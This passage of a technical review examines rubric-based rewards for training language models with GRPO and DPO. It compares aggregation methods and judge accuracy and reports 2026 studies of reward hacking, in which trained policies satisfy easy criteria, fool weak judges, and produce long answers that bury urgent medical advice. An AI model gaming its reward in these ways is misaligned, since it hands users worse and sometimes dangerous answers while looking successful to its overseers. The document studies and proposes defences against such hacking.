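| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | Essential | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Applies the formula correctly | Essential | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | Important | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Says that the patient's acidosis is severe | Optional | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Warns of the risk of overcorrection | Pitfall | 0.9 | No | Yes |
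| **Reward** | | 3.9 in all | 1.0/3.9 = **0.26** | 2.9/3.9 = **0.74** |

Answer B gives four times the recommended dose, yet it gets almost three times the reward of A. The instructions for writing rubrics define an Essential criterion as one that an answer must meet to be valid, but the sum deducts only about a quarter of the reward for missing it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that a policy can learn to exploit this by meeting easy criteria instead of a critical one.

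Pitfalls also need careful wording. Gunjal and colleagues say they phrase them positively, so that an answer earns credit for avoiding the mistake. But the original pitfall in this example reads "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection". If that wording were given a positive weight, a judge that took it literally would reward an answer for leaving out those risks.

### Letting the judge do the aggregation

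In implicit aggregation, the judge receives the whole rubric with its labels and gives the answer one score from 1 to 10, which is rescaled to between 0 and 1. This method needs no hand-chosen numerical weights and only one request per answer. The judge could also give more weight to B's wrong dose than to its good explanation.

The reward is less interpretable, because a developer can read the criteria but can't see which ones an answer failed or how much each one counted. Whole-number scores also produce ties. Of the 16 answers that the policy writes to each prompt, at least seven must share a score with another answer, and GRPO treats answers with equal rewards as equally good.

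In either form, the reward goes into GRPO. The relative weights within a rubric matter, but dividing by their sum makes no difference, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group of answers and so cancels any factor shared by all the rewards for a prompt.

### The medical and scientific results

Gunjal's team trained Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and compared the two rubric methods with three alternatives. In the first, the judge gave each answer a Likert score from 1 to 10. The second did the same but also gave the judge the reference answer. The third used explicit aggregation with the same four general criteria for every prompt, which were that the answer be correct, complete, concise and useful.

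"Rubrics as Rewards" tested the medical policies on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians, and the science policies on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The best rubric method achieved relative gains over the plain Likert score of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. Implicit aggregation did best overall, slightly ahead of the judge that saw the reference answer. The GPQA-Diamond gain is smaller but useful as evidence, because that test does not score answers with rubrics.

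The four general criteria did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. The researchers conclude that general criteria miss what a particular question requires, which is plausible. But only the prompt-specific rubrics contained information from the reference answers, so this comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of specific criteria.

A second experiment separates the two better. It used about 3,500 HealthBench prompts with physician-written criteria for training and 1,000 others for testing. Every rubric method in the table used implicit aggregation.

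| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4 |
| Plain Likert score | 23.9 |
| Likert score, judge sees the expert answer | 31.7 |
| Model-written rubric, without the expert answer | 32.0 |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8 |
| Model-written rubric, based on the expert answer | 35.9 |

Even without an expert answer, a rubric raised the score by 8.1 points over the plain Likert judge. Writing down what to check seems to help a judge even when no powerful model supplies knowledge the judge lacks. When the team tried six models as rubric writers, again without expert answers, the scores ranged from 31.1 to 34.2, and the smallest, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, reached 31.9.

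Part of the gain may come from the test, however. HealthBench also gives credit for each criterion an answer meets, so it suits a policy that has learned to cover many points. Bansal's team found a similar advantage when the test and the training data had the same format.

Gunjal and colleagues say that even their weakest rubric method significantly beat the judge that saw the expert answer, but its lead in the table is only 0.3 points. Two runs reported in different parts of the paper appear to use the same settings but scored 35.9 and 37.2, so differences of a point or so could be due to chance. Physician-written and model-written rubrics therefore performed about equally, provided the model could see an expert answer.

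The importance labels did not help either. With the full rubric, the policy scored 37.2 with labels and 38.8 without them. Removing the pitfall criteria left the score at 37.2, and keeping only the Essential criteria lowered it to 34.9. So a developer may gain more from listing enough criteria than from adjusting their weights, at least when the judge aggregates them.

The paper also suggests that rubrics help small judges most, but the evidence for this comes mostly from one judge. In a separate test of four judges on medical data, the gain over plain Likert scoring was 4.7 points for the smallest, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. It was 0.1 points for the next size up, 0.8 for a larger Qwen model and 2.6 for GPT-4o-mini.

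### Checklists as a source of DPO pairs

Rubrics can also supply pairs for DPO. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) wrote checklists for 130,000 instructions from real conversations with chatbots. They had four small models answer each instruction. Qwen2.5-72B then read the answers, listed the ways an answer could fail, and gave each requirement a weight from 0 to 100. In early tests, policies sometimes learned to write an overview of the answer instead of the answer, so the team added to every checklist a requirement that the answer address the request directly and in a suitable style.

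The route from a checklist to a training pair has four steps:

1. The policy writes two answers to each instruction.
2. Qwen2.5-72B scores each answer from 0 to 100 on every requirement, 25 times, and the team averages the scores. Where a program can check a requirement, such as the presence of a certain word, its result (0 or 100) counts for half.
3. The team keeps the 40% of pairs with the largest gap on any single requirement.
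4. The answer with the higher weighted average becomes the preferred one.

The third step uses information that a single overall score would lose. Two answers can have similar totals but differ sharply on one requirement, and such a pair teaches the model something more precise than a pair that differs a little on every requirement.

The table compares checklists with other ways of choosing the preferred answer, all applied to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench test whether a model follows detailed instructions. The AlpacaEval figures are corrected for length.

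| Source of the preference | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 75.0 | 78.1 | 82.6 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model, 27B | 75.8 | 82.0 | 79.4 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 73.8 | 83.5 | 81.2 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| Judge, four UltraFeedback aspects | 71.5 | 80.0 | 80.8 | 52.8 | 38.7 |
| Judge, one overall score | 73.0 | 76.1 | 81.5 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
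| Judge, checklist | 77.3 | 84.1 | 84.4 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

Only the checklists improved all five results. The paper's title overstates this finding, because the Skywork reward model did better on the two general tests, AlpacaEval and Arena Hard. Checklists work best for following instructions, where the prompt states most of the requirements. When training started from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had no instruction training, checklists did not beat ordinary fine-tuning on FollowBench.

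The fourth and last rows come closest to comparing fixed aspects with criteria for each prompt, since both use the same judge and instructions. The checklists beat the fixed aspects on four tests and lost on AlpacaEval. But they also had help from the checking programs and from averaging 25 scores. The single overall score also used 25 samples and did worse than the checklists on every test, so averaging alone doesn't explain the checklists' advantage.

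The quality of the checklist mattered too. When Qwen2.5-72B wrote the requirements from the instruction, without seeing any answers, the trained policy scored 74.3 on IFEval, slightly below the starting model, and 82.5 on FollowBench, no better than the starting model. On InFoBench, it did as well as with the better checklists.

On RewardBench, checklists were less accurate than ArmoRM in every section except Chat-Hard, and scored only 71.4 on safety. Yet the policy trained with checklists did better than the one trained with ArmoRM on four of the five tests, another sign that RewardBench scores are a poor guide to how useful a reward is in training.

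### Rubrics alongside other rewards

If a rubric has only one criterion, which a program checks against a known answer, explicit aggregation becomes the usual reward for mathematics and code, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Rubrics extend this reward to questions that no program can mark. They can also supplement the program's check, since a right answer may rest on faulty reasoning. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which a mixture of program-checked rewards for closed problems and rubric rewards for open questions did better than either alone.

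OpenAI designed its rules for a production chatbot that it periodically retrains, and kept using the helpfulness reward model alongside them. Developers can give the reward model for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra principles that serve a similar purpose.

### How accurate are judges on single criteria?

Physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets HealthBench's yes-or-no criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians and found a disagreement rate of 22.5%. The rate was highest, at 30.0%, for criteria about asking the user for more context. Since 77% of all verdicts were "yes", chance alone would produce agreement about 65% of the time, so kappa is only about 0.36. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of the benchmark, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 criteria, with a kappa of 0.51. Raters in the first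 batch of HelpSteer2 reached a kappa of 0.465 when rating helpfulness from 0 to 4, so splitting a judgement into yes-or-no criteria does not by itself make it reliable.

Language models do about as well. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested three inexpensive language models on criteria from HealthBench and from RiceChem, a set of students' chemistry answers marked by teaching assistants. They also tested Jev, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. The table shows agreement with the human verdicts, with kappa in brackets. The costs are averages over these and seven other sets of human judgements.

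| Judge | RiceChem | HealthBench | Cost per 1,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 77.8% (0.54) | 70.4% (0.42) | $0.37 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76.1% (0.52) | 79.6% (0.59) | $4.11 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 79.2% (0.56) | 76.4% (0.53) | $0.84 |
| Jev | 81.0% (0.59) | 77.1% (0.54) | $0.01 |

The HealthBench figures are slightly inflated because the data exclude criteria on which the physicians split evenly. OpenAI's judge, by contrast, reached 93.6% accuracy on propositions such as whether an answer contains an apology. Whether an answer asks for enough context is still a matter of opinion, so the accuracy of a yes-or-no verdict depends heavily on how concrete the question is.

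Adding up several verdicts reduces the effect of random errors. If a judge gets 23% of verdicts wrong and the errors are independent, the standard error of a score is 0.42 with one criterion and 0.15 with eight equally weighted criteria. But judges tend to make the same mistakes. On criteria with several levels, the three language models repeated 96% of Jev's most confident errors, whereas independent errors would have matched about half the time. Combining the judges' verdicts did not measurably improve on the best single judge.

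### One criterion at a time, or the whole list?

Rao and Callison-Burch also had each language model judge the criteria both separately, with one criterion per request, and together, with the whole rubric in one request. Either way, the model gave a verdict on every criterion, whereas the judge in implicit aggregation gives only a total.

Reading the whole rubric changed the judges' accuracy by between −0.9 and +2.2 points on the two sets of yes-or-no criteria, and none of the six changes was statistically significant. Only four of the 27 changes across all nine sets were clear. Two judges gained about six points on essays, and two lost four to five points on other sets. Sunkavalli found that separate requests can reduce halo, but they did not generally improve accuracy here.

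Individual verdicts were less stable than the averages. Switching between the two grading methods changed 12% to 24% of verdicts, depending on the judge, while repeating an identical whole-rubric request changed 7% to 14%. A developer who reads individual verdicts to find a policy's weaknesses should therefore look for patterns across many answers.

Judging the criteria in separate requests cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much as judging the whole rubric in one request, although it took almost five times as many requests. Most of the cost comes from the text the judge writes, and the judge writes an explanation for every criterion either way.

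### The price of checking and writing

One pass through 20,000 prompts, with 16 answers each and 7.5 criteria per rubric, requires 2.4 million verdicts. At the rates in the table above, that would cost about $900 with Luna, $9,900 with Gemini and $30 with Jev. In the checklist study, grading took 92 hours on eight H100 chips, about 30 times as long as training the policy. Using five scores per requirement instead of 25 cut the grading time to 40 hours and kept most of the benefit, though the gains on FollowBench became less consistent.

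Having experts write the criteria can cost much more. HealthBench has about 48,000 criteria for its 5,000 conversations. If an expert needed two minutes to write each one, the whole set would take 1,600 hours. Gunjal's medical dataset has about 155,000 criteria. At the same pace, writing them would take about 5,200 hours and cost about $520,000 at $100 an hour. The pace and hourly rate are assumptions, but the estimate shows why the team used a language model.

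Model-written rubrics still require experts when their quality depends on a good reference answer. In the HealthBench experiment, using the expert answer to write the rubrics raised the policy's score from 32.0 to 35.9. Training the policy to imitate the same expert answers gave a score of only 20.4. Writing an answer is a more familiar task for experts than listing ten criteria, and many medical and scientific datasets already contain reference answers.

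## Reward hacking when a policy is trained on rubric scores

Several studies from 2026 found reward hacking in policies trained on rubric scores. A rubric may seem harder to exploit than a reward model that returns one unexplained score, because it lists the qualities it rewards. Go and colleagues' compositional preference models gave this idea some support, since their scores stayed more reliable than an ordinary reward model's when used to pick the best of many answers. However, training optimizes against a reward far more strongly than selection does.

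At least three faults can cause reward hacking. The judge may pass a criterion that the answer doesn't meet. The rubric may omit something important, so that even a perfect judge cannot penalise answers that fail on it. Or the aggregation may let an answer make up for failing a critical criterion by meeting easy ones. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated judge errors from gaps in the rubric, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested the aggregation.

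### Judges that pass unmet criteria

Mahmoud's team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and scientific rubrics. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and others used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, a panel of three leading models checked the same criteria on test answers. The team looked at the criteria that the training judge had just started to pass:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of newly passed criteria that all three panel models reject}}{\text{weight of all newly passed criteria}}$$

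With GPT-4o-mini, this rate rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. A random error by the judge can also turn a fail into a pass, so the rise in the rate is better evidence of hacking than its level.

The team sorted 53,447 of these false passes into three types. In 36% of them, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer never stated, and in 29% it accepted a related but different claim. The proportions were nearly the same for both judges, although the weaker one made about seven times as many errors.

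Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, showed that LLM judges can pass answers that lack the content a criterion requires. They took 1,000 answers that had passed a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met it, leaving only generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still passed 82.0% of the edited answers, and GPT-5.4-mini passed 69.8%. In one example, the criterion requires the model to ask where a patient lives, but the judge passes an answer that only remarks that guidelines differ between regions.

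### What the rubric leaves out

Some reward hacking remained even with a better judge. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge to answers from the starting model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it did not. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

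The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% went to checking that claims were true or that the answer avoided a fault. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble. A correction for length, like the one in ArmoRM, would not catch the false claims. This evidence is correlational, since Mahmoud's team did not train on a rubric with more weight on faults.

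### How easy criteria make up for a critical one

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models with GRPO for 300 steps. The medical rubrics had around 30 criteria per prompt. A model called Doubao-mini judged each criterion, and the reward was a weighted sum of its verdicts.

The researchers then scored the medical policies on HealthBench in two ways. Coverage uses the detailed criteria for each conversation, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness uses separate physician-written criteria that played no part in training. One example is whether the answer clearly states an emergency referral. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged both. For the smaller model, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The larger model's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5.

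Comparisons by two other judges, one from a different model family, provide a check on this result. Without seeing any rubric, GPT-5.6 Luna preferred the untrained small model in 94% of the medical pairs it could decide, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 66%. The trained model's answers were also about four times as long. Given only "My baby has a fever", it wrote 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which requires that the answer not bury the referral in text.

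A weighted sum gives a fixed number of points for each criterion, however hard it is to meet. In one training prompt, a user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The rubric has 32 criteria with weights totalling 233, which the researchers sorted into four groups. The table applies the group weights to three invented answers. Suppose that telling the user to seek urgent care is worth 10 of the 59 points for recognising the emergency. Only answer A gives this advice.

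| Group | Weight | A: short, urgent | B: long, not urgent | C: thorough, not urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises the emergency | 59 | 59 | 49 | 49 |
| Explains possible causes | 118 | 40 | 80 | 118 |
| Describes the expected tests | 36 | 0 | 36 | 36 |
| Communicates clearly | 20 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| **Reward, weighted sum** | | **0.51** | **0.75** | **0.96** |
| **Reward, grouped** | | **0.34** | **0.15** | **0.75** |

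Under the weighted sum, B loses 10 points for omitting the urgent advice but gains 76 by saying more about causes and tests. Conjunctive grouping pays a group's full weight if the answer meets every criterion in it, and otherwise nothing:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

W_k is the total weight of group k, and q_i is 1 if the answer meets criterion i and 0 otherwise. A now scores higher than B. But C still scores higher than A without sending the user to a doctor, because the total is still a sum of the group scores and the emergency group has only a quarter of the weight.

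Grouping also makes the policy gain less from meeting easy criteria scattered across groups and more from completing a group it has nearly finished. In a group of five equal criteria, a weighted sum always adds a fifth of the group's weight for meeting one of them. With grouping, meeting that criterion adds reward only if the answer also meets the other four. If the policy meets each of those four half the time, independently, the expected gain is 6% of the group's weight, and if it meets each 90% of the time, the gain is 66%.

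### How much grouping recovered

The full method, ProRubric, also uses a language model to rewrite each group as a short description and add a failure clause, which cancels the group's credit if, for example, the answer presents the accident as non-urgent. This step runs once per prompt, before training. The table gives results for the four-billion-parameter model in medicine.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
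|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, plus a criterion for staying on the question | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric, plus the same extra criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |

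Grouping the unchanged criteria recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost (about 32%), and ProRubric recovered 38%. Shorter answers barely helped. However, a single overall score did as well as ProRubric, and so did a version that gave partial credit for each group (36.3). The results are therefore evidence against judging criteria separately and adding up the verdicts, but not evidence that all-or-nothing groups are the best replacement.

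The paper's abstract overstates its case in saying that the medical criteria did not cause the problem, because adding one missing criterion recovered nearly as much as grouping did. The two changes together worked best. Part of that gain may come from training on what the evaluation measures, since the added criterion is much the same as the appropriateness measure.

These runs also had no KL penalty. A strong penalty raised the weighted-sum policy's appropriateness to 49.3, but its coverage was only 28.4, so the policy had learned little. With a milder penalty, the weighted-sum policy scored 27.9 on appropriateness and 27.7 on coverage, while ProRubric scored 48.0 and 30.5. Combining grouping with a KL penalty may therefore work much better than either alone.

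Fine-tuning a model to imitate answers that a rubric had picked as the best of six scored even higher on appropriateness, at 66.3, with coverage about equal to ProRubric's. It did worse outside medicine, losing 5.1 points on GPQA-Diamond, while the weighted sum gained 3.6. Still, this suggests that a rubric can be safe for choosing among finished answers even when it is unsafe as a target for reinforcement learning.

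ProRubric also had drawbacks. It scored 1.8 points below the weighted sum on ResearchQA, a science benchmark that rewards broad coverage, and its medical answers were still more than three times as long as the starting model's. When all the criteria were in one group, every answer got the same reward in about two-thirds of GRPO's sampled groups, so the policy learned nothing from those groups.

The effect of a weighted sum also varies by subject. With the same four criteria for each subject, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing, an increase the researchers could not explain.

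### Rubric Dropout

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) changed which criteria counted at each step, but kept the criteria themselves and the weighted sum the same. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical or scientific rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the policy on new prompts with different rubrics, from HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science. Both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked these test answers. Sonnet costs about 20 times as much, so it was too expensive to use on every training answer.

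The hidden measure here is a stronger judge's score on rubrics not used in training. It can reveal cases where the training judge wrongly passed an answer, but it can miss faults that neither the training rubrics nor the test rubrics cover.

In medicine, the score Sonnet gave the largest model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave it kept rising to 72%. The gap between the two judges' scores grew from 29 to 44 points. In science, Sonnet's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

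Rubric Dropout removes a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step and computes the reward from the rest. If a policy learns to open every answer with a bulleted summary, the summary earns credit for "well-organized" only on the steps that keep that criterion.

The rewards for all 16 sampled answers to a prompt must use the same subset of criteria, because GRPO compares the answers with one another. Suppose two answers are identical, and each meets only the first three of six equally weighted criteria. If one answer's reward used the first three criteria and the other's used the last three, the rewards would be 1 and 0. GRPO would then train the model to make the same text both more and less likely. With a shared subset, the two rewards are always equal.

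Yang and colleagues also give an argument for why dropout should discourage narrow tricks. Let d_k be the difference between two answers' verdicts on criterion k, w_k its weight, and f the chance of dropping it. One answer's lead over the other, before normalisation, then has

$$\text{mean} = (1-f)\sum_k w_k d_k, \qquad \text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2 d_k^2$$

With f at 0.5, a lead of 4 points shrinks to 2 on average, whichever criteria it comes from. Its standard deviation is 2 if it comes from one criterion with a weight of 4, but only 1 if it comes from four criteria with a weight of 1 each, so broad improvement gives a steadier signal. The team offers this as intuition, not a proven mechanism.

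The table shows Sonnet's scores. The last three columns are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Model and task | Peak without dropout | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |

For the 8B model, dropping half the criteria recovered about two of the three points lost in medicine and seven of the 17 lost in science. Dropout required no extra judging, and rewards on the training prompts stayed within about a point of those without it. Dropping 60% of the criteria in medicine did slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes a good answer.

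The medical gains are uncertain because nearly every result comes from one training run. Two runs of the 4B medical policy with 50% dropout scored 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 for the single run without dropout. The larger gains in science are more convincing.

Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words, which weakens dropout. If three criteria state the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, dropout removes all three only one time in eight. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and removes them together. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in all six reported comparisons, but 1.1 points lower in the earlier pair of 4B medical runs.

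Stopping early would have helped more than either version. The peak without dropout is higher than every later average in the table, so a developer who can occasionally check the policy with a stronger judge could keep the version from around the peak. Mahmoud and colleagues found a stopping signal that needs no second judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely it was to produce those answers without the rubric. This difference shrank while the policy was actually improving. Its best value came within 100 steps of the panel's peak in every run, whereas the training judge's score kept rising to the end or close to it.

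### Repairing the rubric before or during training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, try to find a rubric's gaps before a policy can exploit them. In their method, RubricArmor, a language model writes an answer that meets every criterion but fails the task. A second request, which omits the rubric, checks that the fault is real and serious. The method then revises the rubric until the bad answer fails at least one criterion, and repeats the process for up to seven rounds. For example, a rubric on the capital of France that checks only for "Paris" gives full marks to an answer that places Paris in Asia, so the method adds a check for that error.

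The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, averaged over nine test sets, compared with 70.1% before repair. Repair barely lengthened the rubrics, so the gain came from better criteria rather than more of them. Policies trained on the repaired rubrics had the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. With Qwen3-4B, the style-corrected win rate on Arena Hard was 75.6%, compared with 72.5% for unrepaired rubrics. The study did not track rubric scores against hidden quality during training, so its evidence that RubricArmor reduces hacking is only indirect. Repairing each rubric takes several rounds of model requests, although the process stops early for more than half of the prompts.

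MetaRubric repairs its rubric during training. For each criterion, the judge gives separate scores for whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is there and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts, so scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8 earn 0.1. After each stage, the method gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the policy often fails. It also rewrites vague criteria, for instance changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". It keeps a revision only if it brings the judge closer to a reference panel and preserves the original requirement.

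With Qwen3-4B, MetaRubric scored 13.0 for accuracy on HealthBench-Hard, compared with 10.6 for GRPO with a fixed rubric. Removing the evidence checks lowered the score by 1.2 points. But Dr. GRPO, a variant of the training algorithm, scored 13.3 without any of MetaRubric's repairs, so the comparison with plain GRPO may overstate their value. Training a new policy on the final rubric gave only 9.0, which suggests that the revisions suit one policy's errors at one stage and don't make the rubric better in general. Each result comes from a single run.

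### Are ordinary reward models easier to hack?

Ordinary reward models show the same pattern as the rubrics in the dropout experiments. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that as training against a learned reward model continues, the score from a better reward model rises, peaks and then falls. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces over-optimisation to the top of the scale, where the reward does not reliably distinguish excellent answers from great ones. Rubrics can have this problem too. When a policy already receives 98% of the available reward, as in the medical dropout runs, much of the remainder may depend on the judge's mistakes.

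None of these rubric studies trained a matching policy on an ordinary reward model and tracked its hidden quality, so they cannot show which kind of reward is easier to hack. Viswanathan and colleagues trained the same model on the same instructions, using DPO pairs from either checklists or reward models, but compared only the final benchmark results. Gunjal and colleagues, who compared rubrics with Likert scores, did not test for over-optimisation either.

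The closest matched test compares the weighted sum with the one-overall-score row in the ProRubric table, which used the same prompts, criteria and training judge. The weighted sum of separate verdicts did worse than the single score on both appropriateness and coverage. The judge read the rubric in both cases, so this comparison doesn't test a reward model without one. But it is evidence against the claim that scoring visible criteria separately makes a reward harder to exploit.

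### What the visible criteria contributed

The criteria were more useful for finding the problem than for preventing it. At step 600 of the 8B medical dropout runs, the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, passed 87.7% of criteria without dropout and 87.1% with half of them dropped, so its total could not show which policy was better. Sonnet passed 48.7% without dropout and 52.3% with it. The individual verdicts also showed that the policies differed most on criteria about taking the user's context into account, where Sonnet's pass rate was 31.3% without dropout and 44.0% with it.

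Developers can find some weaknesses before training. ProRubric edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without explaining it raised the weighted-sum reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. After grouping, naming an item no longer raised the reward. Developers could make the same edits to test an ordinary reward model, as Reber and colleagues did with RATE, but its single score would not show which requirement the credit was for.

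To see which criteria a policy is exploiting, a developer needs a stronger judge or a person to recheck some of the answers, because a false pass looks the same as a real one in the training judge's verdicts.
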